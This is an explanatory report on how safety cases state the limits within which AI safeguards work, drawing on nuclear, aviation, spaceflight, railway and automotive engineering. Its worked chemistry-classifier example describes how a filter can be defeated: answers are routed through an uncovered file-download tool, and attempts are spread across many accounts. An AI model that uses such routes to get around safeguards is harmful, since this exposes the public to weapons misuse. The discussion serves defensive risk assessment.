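# Stating the limits within which an AI safety technique is claimed to work

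## What a safety case claims, and under what conditions

An AI safety technique is any measure a developer takes to lower the risk from an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden) on what users type, monitor what models do, and restrict who can use them. All of these have limits. A filter that stops amateurs may not stop professionals, and tests of one model may reveal little about its successor. A technique's operating envelope is the set of capabilities, deployment conditions and threats for which a developer claims the technique works.

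Engineers in older industries state limits of this kind in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which binds British defence contractors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An argument that an armoured vehicle is safe on roads therefore does not show that it is safe in a river. AI researchers have since adopted the definition. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for an argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context.

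Safety cases entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that this approach gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners believe in them, but critics object that a poor case that is badly reviewed creates false confidence.

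### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

The objective is the standard the system has to meet, ideally a level of risk. In their example, the system's yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. They expect early AI safety cases to use a looser standard, such as a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection.

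The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the system meets it. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that outside controls would stop it. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe.

AISI expects the evidence to include experiments, mathematical and conceptual reasons why a method should work, facts about the company and the deployment, and failed attempts to break the system. Failed attempts by a red team (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) are good evidence only if the team's members were capable and had a reason to try hard. If they could not keep refining an attack after each failure, their result covers only attackers who give up early.

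The scope of a safety case is the range of conditions under which its argument holds. In Buhl and colleagues' version, the scope includes which later changes require a new case.

### Turning "it works" into a claim with limits

Compare two claims about a classifier. The first is "it blocks dangerous chemistry requests". The second is "it works for these models, in these deployments, against these threats". A customer who reads only the first cannot tell whether it covers the customer's own use, and the developer can explain away any failure as an unusual case. The second fits on one line:

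For every combination (*c*, *d*, *t*) in *E*: *R*(*c*, *d*, *t*) ≤ *r*

- *c* is what the model can do. Testers measure it, and the answer depends on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the most the model is capable of.
- *d* stands for the deployment conditions, the facts about use on which the claim depends: who has access, with which tools, under what monitoring.
- *t* is a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, with what resources and by what route. The source of the threat may be a person or the model itself.
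- *E* is the operating envelope, *R* is the risk that remains with the technique in place, and *r* is the level that the developer has promised not to exceed.

The claim is false if even one combination inside *E* carries too much risk, and it does not cover combinations outside *E*. If a model leaves the envelope, its developer no longer has an argument that the model is safe, though it has not necessarily become dangerous.

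No developer can test every combination of conditions, so part of a safety case rests on assumptions. If some of these assumptions fail, the whole argument fails. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows one way to expose them, in a worked safety case for a coding agent. Each step in that case can include a "warrant", which states what the step depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo a claim.

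Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly states an assumption that its conclusion depends on. Its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient. If Anthropic overlooked a route to catastrophe, the conclusion could be wrong even if every claim about the known routes were true.

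### A worked case: the chemistry classifier

Suppose a company offers a chat model with a good knowledge of chemistry. The company runs a classifier over every request and reply and blocks anything that would help someone make a chemical weapon. This is a safeguard, meaning a safety technique that works at deployment to prevent people from misusing a model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

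The company's threat model assumes ten amateurs a year, each working alone. The classifier misses one disguised request in 10,000, and the company bars anyone who has made 50 attempts, so each amateur has about a 0.5% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). An amateur with an answer has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years. The company has promised no more than 0.001 a year, so the claim holds.

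| Situation | What changes | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| As first deployed | – | 0.0005 |
| Stronger model | An answer leads to an attack 1 time in 10 | 0.005 |
| New tool | Answers reach the user by a route the classifier does not cover | 0.1 |
| Better-funded attacker | One team makes 20,000 attempts | 0.009 from that team alone |

With the stronger model, the classifier misses the same number of requests as before, so the block rate doesn't change. But each miss does more damage, because the new model's answers are good enough to correct an amateur's mistakes.

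The new tool lets the model write files for the user to download. The classifier scans the chat but not the files, so anyone who asks for the answer in a file gets it. The model and the attackers are the same as before. More generally, the UK Ministry of Defence warns contractors that a normal function that contributes to no hazard in one setting can produce hazardous behaviour in another.

The better-funded team spreads its 20,000 attempts over many accounts. At one miss in 10,000, it has about an 86% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between attackers in a similar way. One threshold concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns help for teams with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and for this threshold Anthropic recommends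 that developers hold their protections to a higher standard.

The arithmetic also depends on the unstated assumption that each attempt is independent of the others. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so 86% is probably too low. The amateurs' 0.5% is even less reliable, because if somebody posts a working disguise online, all ten can copy it.

Something close to the new-tool case has happened. Constantin (2026) reported in a news article, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The classifiers' performance elsewhere was irrelevant to these exchanges. Anthropic has since downgraded its February verdict.

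### Boundary, margin and trigger

To rely on the chemistry claim, a customer or regulator needs to know the limits within which it holds, how much margin the company has left between those limits and the point of failure, and what the company will do when somebody exceeds the limits.

A safety case must state the limits of its claim in terms that a person can check, such as "this model version, chat only, no file tools, at most 50 attempts per person", rather than in vague terms such as "ordinary misuse".

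The safety margin is the gap between the conditions the company allows in use and those in which it expects the technique to fail. In the example, risk reaches the promised limit at about 100 attempts per person, and the company stops people at 50. Capability has a similar margin, since an amateur's odds with an answer in hand could double, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, before risk reached the limit.

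Using one of these margins reduces the other, though. The risk stays under the limit if each amateur has 75 attempts, or if the odds rise to 1.5 in 100, but if both happen, expected attacks come to 0.0011 a year, which is over the limit. This is why the formula covers every *combination*, and why a list of separate limits can mislead. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for managers of British defence projects, includes a question about whether several limitations on use might interact in a way that makes the system less safe. It also prompts managers to ask how the people who need to know about a limit will hear of it, and how anyone will enforce it.

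Margins also protect against measurement error. Anthropic (2026) reports in the published history of its policy that in October 2024 it acknowledged some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Still, a developer that sets its boundary exactly at the measured point of failure has no protection against such a mistake.

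Triggers determine what happens at the boundary of a claim. A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that suspends the claim until the developer has reassessed it. For the classifier, the company might name the release of a new model, the addition of any tool, or the discovery of a disguise that works more than once in 1,000 attempts. Each trigger needs an action attached, for instance keeping the file tool off until the classifier covers files, because otherwise the company has promised only to notice the change. The UK Ministry of Defence places a similar duty on its contractors, who must look for observable features of a system that could serve as triggers for protective measures, and must review and update the safety case so that it remains valid after changes.

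Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have been slower to adopt this part of the tradition. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development to decommissioning, whereas AI researchers, they argue, concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. This criticism applies to much of the literature they survey, but it is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend updating a safety case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards).

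### Where developers publish these claims

Developers spread the material of a safety case over several kinds of document.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from the company's models. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.4 since July 2026, which contains capability thresholds and the protections the company plans for each. A framework applies to all of a developer's most advanced models, so it contains no finding that any particular model is safe. Buhl and colleagues point out that even if a model complies with the framework, the developer would still have to show why the model poses an acceptable risk.

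A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Of these documents, only the system card regularly makes claims about a single model. Anthropic issues one with each release, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose, taking its safety techniques into account. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with some that the company uses only internally. Anthropic has also written risk analyses of single models, including a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and, in April, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

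For the chemistry classifier, this division could leave the threshold in the framework, the test results in the system card and the assumptions about attackers in the risk report. Readers would have to assemble the envelope from three documents that might have different dates. A model released just after one risk report may not be covered by another for months. Anthropic partly closes that gap by promising to publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. This promise does not cover a modest upgrade or a new tool for an old model.

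## Operating limits in aviation and nuclear power, 1960s to 1990s

The limits in the chemistry example came from a few lines of arithmetic. Engineers who license reactors and airliners start from much longer analyses and have to reduce them to a short list of numbers that an operator can check during a shift.

### From a safety analysis to written limits

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must propose technical specifications, which are written limits that become part of the licence. *Technical specifications*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from December 1968, requires these limits to come from the plant's safety analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes the limit. Operators must therefore keep the plant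 within the conditions the analysis assumed. If a licence has no designated specifications, the regulation treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications.

| Type of requirement | What it covers | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Process variables that protect the physical barriers against a radioactive release | Shut down if the plant exceeds it, report the cause, and restart only with the NRC's permission |
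| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection acts, early enough to prevent a breach of the safety limit | Take appropriate action if the automatic system does not work, which may mean shutting down |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest equipment performance that safe operation requires | Shut down, or follow a remedy that the specifications allow |
| Surveillance requirement | Evidence that the plant still meets its other limits | Test, calibrate or inspect the equipment |

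In 1995 the NRC amended the regulation to include its criteria for what needs a limiting condition. One criterion covers any variable, design feature or operating restriction that certain accident analyses use as a starting assumption. If that assumption were false, the safety argument would fail. Another criterion covers equipment that operating experience has shown to be important, so limits can be added that the original analysts did not foresee.

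Limiting conditions also cover backup equipment. A plant might need only one of its two emergency pumps, but the analysis assumes that any single component can fail. The NRC therefore generally requires all the redundant parts of a safety system to be in working order.

### One reactor limit, from physics to the clock

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2004) explains the physics behind the core limits of a common type of American reactor. Cooling water flows past metal tubes, called cladding, that hold the uranium fuel. Normally the water boils at the cladding in small bubbles, which carry heat away well. If the fuel produces too much heat for the conditions, a film of steam forms and insulates the cladding. The cladding then heats up sharply and weakens as its zirconium reacts with the water, and radioactive material may escape into the coolant. Fuel that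 melts at its centre can also expand and break the cladding.

Engineers predict when the steam film will form with a formula fitted to experiments. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, the NRC (2014) requires the heat flow at which the formula predicts a film to be at least 1.14 times the actual heat flow. The margin allows for error in the formula. The design standard is a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the film does not form on the hottest fuel rod.

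The fuel's centre must also stay below 5,080°F. This limit falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy that a tonne of fuel has produced, so at 30,000 megawatt-days it is 4,906°F. Nobody has to repeat the safety analysis to find the limit for older fuel.

Operators have no gauge for either quantity. They can read the reactor's power, pressure and coolant temperature, so the specification gives them a chart of the permitted combinations. The chart fits the earlier formula for an operating envelope, because a temperature that is safe at one pressure may be unsafe at another.

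The next limit is the setting for the automatic shutdown, or trip, which engineers work out backwards from the safety limit. At Salem, an American plant, the safety limit for coolant pressure is 2,735 psi, according to Salem Study System's *Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft study guide. Suppose pressure could rise another 150 psi after the trip signal, and the gauge could read 50 psi too low (both figures are invented). The trip would then have to be set at 2,535 psi or below. In normal operation, operators keep within even narrower limits, so that any accident would start from conditions the analysts had assumed.

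If the Salem reactor exceeds its core limit, operators have one hour to bring it to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. They don't have to debate during that hour whether the limit was too cautious. They also have an hour to deal with excess coolant pressure while the reactor is running, but only five minutes if it is already shut down, because high pressure is more dangerous in a cooler vessel, whose steel is more brittle.

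### Margins for speed and strength

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* for large aircraft require a margin between the speeds that pilots may use and the higher speed for which engineers design the airframe, called the design dive speed. The dive speed affects the loads that the structure must bear and the speeds at which engineers check for flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing. The design cruising speed may be at most 80% of the dive speed, unless the manufacturer justifies a smaller gap by calculation. The maximum operating speed, which pilots may not deliberately exceed, can be no higher than the design cruising speed. Under the 80% limit, an aircraft with a dive speed of 400 knots would have a maximum operating speed of at most 320 knots.

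The margin must be at least as large as the speed an aircraft would gain after a specified disturbance. According to the text of the rule reproduced by LegalFix, a legal website, the calculation starts with an aircraft in steady flight at its design cruising speed. After something disturbs it, the aircraft flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and then the pilot pulls up at 1.5 times the force of gravity. The 20 seconds are, in effect, an assumption about how quickly a crew recovers.

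In *Design Dive Speed* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes one accepted way to allow for weather in the margin. The FAA also expects the margin to cover instrument errors and small differences between aircraft of the same design. Because each part of the margin has a stated purpose, a manufacturer can argue about one part without revisiting the others.

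Gulfstream proposed a smaller margin for its GVII-G400 jet because the flight controls automatically prevent the dive that the rule describes, according to a notice in the Federal Register. That argument holds only while the protection works. An FAA working group that reviewed real cases of excessive speed proposed testing such designs against a steeper disturbance of 15 degrees and adding a requirement for when the protection fails.

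Aircraft structures also have a strength margin. The limit load is the greatest load engineers expect in service, and the ultimate load is 1.5 times as large. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must hold 150 tonnes without breaking.

To test these margins, engineers load structures beyond anything an airline should impose, and test pilots fly faster than airline crews are allowed to. The permitted range therefore lies inside the tested range. Some of the evidence still comes from calculation. The 20-second disturbance is an analytical condition, and the FAA working group wanted to make clear that manufacturers do not have to test it in flight.

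### Challenger: a limit on the wrong temperature

A test beyond the normal range can also expose a fault that nobody was looking for. In 1977 engineers filled a steel casing for the space shuttle's booster rockets with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The casing held, but the joints between its segments opened under pressure, whereas the designers had expected them to close. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and a wider gap was harder to seal. A NASA engineer said it was unacceptable to leave the design as it was. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, doubted that the gap would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

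On 28 January 1986 one of these joints leaked hot gas, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to the joint's design and to both organisations' failure to act on their test results.

Cold made the fault worse. The gap opens within about 0.6 seconds of ignition, and the squeezed ring has to spring back fast enough to keep it sealed. The Presidential Commission reported that a ring at 75°F is five times more responsive than one at 30°F. The air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, and the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F.

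The Challenger launch met NASA's temperature limits as the agency's managers interpreted them. The launch rules set a minimum of 31°F but included nothing about the temperature of the joints. Engineers had supposedly qualified the motor for 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, took this to be the average temperature of the propellant, which he put at 55°F. Allan McDonald of Thiokol objected that so large a mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees in hours of extreme cold. Its temperature was therefore a poor guide to that of the joints. Investigators later calculated that the propellant had been at 57°F, about 29 degrees warmer than the coldest part of the joint.

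The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy replied that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, told the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Reviewers of a safety case are supposed to presume that a system is not ready until they are shown that it is.

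#### What the flight data showed

When managers looked at the history of O-ring damage that evening, they compared only the flights that had suffered some. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any obvious pattern. The undamaged flights would have changed the picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

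If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern was still strong enough to justify waiting.

The data did not show the temperature at which a joint would fail. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, and the damaged joints had held on every earlier flight. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that the second-worst leak past a seal had occurred at about the highest launch temperature. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who opposed the launch, could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five joints did not fail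 even on Challenger's last flight.

Later tests on a small-scale rig explained some of the confusion. With a starting gap of 0.020 inches, rings mostly sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, the probable average in Challenger's failed joint, they did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without leaking only at 55°F or above. A temperature limit that ignored the gap would therefore have been too strict for some joints or too loose for others. The engineers' figure of 53°F was close to the 55°F found for the narrower gap, but the engineers had chosen it only because no earlier flight had been colder.

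#### A margin that changed with experience

The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. Once damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol began to define how much was acceptable. At a review in 1984 they accepted a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches of erosion because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. In 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although a recent model had predicted at most 0.070. Mulloy later compared more favourable figures. The worst erosion in a casing joint was 0.053 inches, and a ring with 0.125 inches missing had sealed. But those tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they could not show how much damage a cold ring would survive.

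NASA imposed a formal launch constraint after the 1985 damage. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A reactor operator who exceeds a safety limit cannot waive the resulting shutdown, because only the NRC can authorise the restart.

### Ariane 5: proven software on a new trajectory

Ten years later, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the hardware was working and the fault was in guidance software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4.

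The software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, and then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within that range with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert. The code had no protection against this error, so the guidance computer shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

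The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had added it to earlier Ariane rockets so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and they had used it for that once, in 1989. They kept it on Ariane 5 for commonality with Ariane 4.

Engineers had deliberately omitted this protection to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four, believing that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small. For horizontal speed, this was true only on the older rocket's trajectory. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code itself and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

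The Board concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the real guidance unit on the ground would have exposed the failure. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real unit with a software model, partly because they considered the unit already qualified.

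The Board wanted every mission-critical device to carry a "declaration of limitation" listing the restrictions on its use. It also told engineers to identify the implicit assumptions in their code and check them against those restrictions. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to run real trajectories through the guidance electronics. It also promised a better exchange of information, so that the people who build a whole rocket learn how each part can fail, and the people who build a part learn how others will use it. Later standards for reused components and automated driving develop the same idea.

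### Which of these conditions AI meets

Reactor and aircraft limits work largely because operators can measure the quantities involved. AI developers can measure many deployment conditions, such as the number of attempts per user or the tools a model can reach. Capability is harder to measure because test scores, unlike temperature readings, depend on how the tester elicits the capability. A developer could also measure a benchmark score precisely and still be monitoring the wrong quantity, as NASA was when it calculated the propellant's temperature before the Challenger launch.

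AI developers' biggest disadvantage is that they lack the kind of known physics that reactor engineers rely on. Reactor engineers can run experiments at selected points and calculate what happens between them, because heat and water follow the same laws throughout. AI developers have no comparably reliable formula for how a classifier's miss rate will change with a new model, a new language or a more determined attacker. Their position is closer to that of Thiokol's engineers, who knew the coldest conditions they had flown in and had good reason to worry about anything colder, but could not calculate the temperature at which the seal would fail.

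Testing to failure is easier for AI in one respect, because a red team can attack a copy of a classifier thousands of times for far less than it costs to break a wing. Unlike metal, however, attackers learn, so a classifier that survives this month's methods may fail against next month's. How much such tests can prove is partly a statistical question, discussed later with the evidence on AI safeguards.

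There is also more reason to doubt backups in AI than in a reactor. Two pumps may wear out at different times, but Ariane 5's two guidance computers failed at almost the same time because they ran the same code. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same attack.

The Ariane Board's declaration of limitation requires no new science. The guidance unit's supplier needed only to write down the largest value its software could convert, and somebody could then have compared that number with Ariane 5's planned flight. A developer that has tested a classifier only on English-language chat can likewise record that fact, even if it cannot predict how the classifier would perform in other languages.

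## Limits for components, automated driving and changing software, 1998 to 2024

Ariane 5's guidance unit failed on a trajectory that the supplier's specification did not include. Suppliers often don't know how customers will use their parts. AI developers that sell access to a model or a classifier have the same problem, because their customers decide which tools to connect and who may use the result. A supplier can state the conditions under which its product is safe and leave the customer to meet them, since it cannot show that every possible use is safe. Engineers have made this a formal procedure since the late 1990s.

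### The safety manual

IEC 61508, whose first parts appeared in 1998, is an international standard for electronics that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. The manufacturer of the tank's level sensor knows how the sensor can fail. But according to *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group called The 61508 Association, the manufacturer typically has no direct knowledge of the rest of the safety system, the conditions in the plant or the facilities for maintenance. The plant's designers know these things but seldom know the sensor's internal design.

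The standard therefore requires a safety manual for every component that a manufacturer claims is compliant. The manual lists the ways the component can fail and how often to expect each. The manufacturer often can't label a failure as safe or dangerous, because that depends on how the component is used. A valve that jams shut may be safe on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line. The Association's checklist for manuals has 22 items, including the intended applications, environmental restrictions, the longest interval between tests, any functions that customers must not use for safety, and how to report faults to the manufacturer.

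Software doesn't wear out, so its manual focuses on interfaces, computing resources and the environment in which the program runs. Because programmers can't design for every system that might include their code, they make assumptions, which the manual has to list.

Many suppliers also offer a certificate from an outside assessor. IEC 61508 does not require one, and a product with a certificate but no manual does not comply. The 61508 Association warns buyers that the figures on a certificate may be a best case for one configuration, and that another arrangement of the same product might not reach any of the standard's safety levels. It also objects to failure rates given to two or three decimal places, which are misleading because engineers can predict these rates only to within an order of magnitude. When an AI developer publishes a classifier's block rate from a single set of tests, that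 figure is closer to a certificate than to a manual.

### Assumptions of use in cars

The car industry's related standard, ISO 26262, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Renesas, a chipmaker, gives operating systems as a typical example. The supplier designs the part on assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever builds it into a vehicle has to establish that those assumptions are valid.

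Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety document from another chipmaker, calls these conditions "assumptions of use" and makes the customer responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines software as safe if it meets specific safety requirements under the conditions in its safety manual.

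Some assumptions are easy to check. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements, for equipment that exchanges safety messages, include a rule that the receiving program must run at shorter intervals than its timeout, so an engineer only has to compare two numbers. Others are easy to overlook. Texas Instruments calculates safety figures for its chips assuming the neutron exposure at sea level in New York City. Neutrons from cosmic rays can corrupt a chip's memory, and they are more common at high altitude, where there is less air to absorb them.

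### Railway conditions with a named recipient

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, has stricter rules for passing on such assumptions, which it calls safety-related application conditions. The rules described here come from NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch publication of the standard. CENELEC, the European body responsible for the standard, replaced that edition with *Railway Application* (2026) in May 2026.

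Engineers must link each condition to at least one hazard. If they can't identify what might go wrong when somebody breaks the condition, either it isn't a safety condition or their hazard analysis is incomplete. They must also identify who receives each condition, such as an installer or operator, and that person must be able to understand it without consulting other documents.

Anyone who builds a larger system must either provide evidence of having met each condition in the safety cases of its parts or pass that condition on to the next user. Several companies may pass on the same condition in turn.

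The standard says that more generic products usually need more conditions, because their suppliers know less about how customers will use them. By that reasoning, a general-purpose AI model would need unusually many. Every condition creates work for somebody else. Suppliers can reduce that work by designing out hazards where possible and avoiding conditions that are unclear or unreasonable to apply. The standard also mentions a more dangerous case, where the customer wrongly believes it has implemented a condition.

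#### How a user discharges an assumption

Suppose a company builds a trackside signal controller around a chip whose safety figures assume sea-level neutron exposure. Most of the numbers here are invented. At sea level, neutrons cause 40 memory errors per billion hours. The company counts half of these as harmless, which is Texas Instruments' default for errors of this type, and its error checks catch 90% of the rest. That leaves 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 dangerous errors per billion hours, within the company's limit of 5.

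The 2018 edition of EN 50129 notes that signalling equipment does not normally operate above 1,800 metres. If neutrons are five times as common at that height, the rate becomes 10, which is twice the limit. The company could bring the rate down to 4 by improving its checks to catch 96% of the harmful errors. Its test results would then resolve the assumption, so the company would not need to pass it on to the railway.

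Alternatively, the company could keep the design and restrict its use. The controller can tolerate 2.5 times the sea-level exposure, which in this example occurs at 1,000 metres. The company would then write a condition for the railway, following the template in the standard:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SC-017 |
| Title | Maximum altitude |
| Origin | Chip supplier's assumption about neutron exposure |
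| Hazard | An undetected memory error makes the controller show a green signal when the line is occupied |
| Receiver | Installation engineer |
| Text | Do not install this controller more than 1,000 metres above sea level |
| Verification | Compare the surveyed height of the site with the limit |

The installation engineer can check this with a map, without knowing anything about neutrons. The company did what the reactor engineers did when they turned fuel temperature into limits on power and pressure.

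### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Assumptions about how people will behave are much harder to check. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. If the pilots countered it with the switches on their control wheels and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both accident flights the left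 sensor's reading was wrong. It differed from the right sensor's by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that analysis in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report that relied on preliminary findings about the accidents. Boeing had classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Its assessment made four assumptions about the crew:

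- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and Boeing used them for the flight controls of all its models. Boeing also had pilots face the hazard in a simulator. It moved the simulated tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause the movement. The tests therefore left out the warnings that the same false reading set off in the real aircraft: a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

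Three crews faced the full combination and responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The next day's crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched the motor off, then back on about half a minute before impact, after which MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

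The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that neither accident crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator had expected. The Board did not fault the pilots for this. It cited a general view among industry experts that an aircraft's design should limit the consequences of human error.

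In November 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA turned the assumption into a written instruction to pilots. An emergency directive added the signs of a false reading to the flight manual and told crews to leave the motor switched off. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. A correct instruction can still give little protection if people have to remember it while dealing with several warnings at once.

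The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. AI developers make a similar assumption when they count on a reviewer to act on a monitor's alerts. A fair test of that assumption would have to include the false alarms and other work that the reviewer faces on an ordinary day.

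### The operational design domain of automated vehicles

A self-driving car has to do some of the checking that the railway's installer did with a map. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. ISO 34503, from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing these conditions and sorts them into scenery, such as types of road and junction; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

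A developer might describe an invented motorway system like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the vehicle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped motorways with a central barrier and no roadworks | Satellite position, stored map, cameras |
| Weather | No snow, and visibility of at least 150 metres | Cameras, rain sensor, thermometer |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h on a dry road, 40 km/h on a wet one | Wheel sensors |

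The speed limit depends on the weather, so the developer can't treat the rows as separate limits, any more than the chemistry company could.

The required response at the boundary depends on the vehicle's level of automation. At level 3, a person in the driving seat must take over when the system signals them to. At level 4, the vehicle must be able to reach what SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition without human help, usually by stopping in a suitable place.

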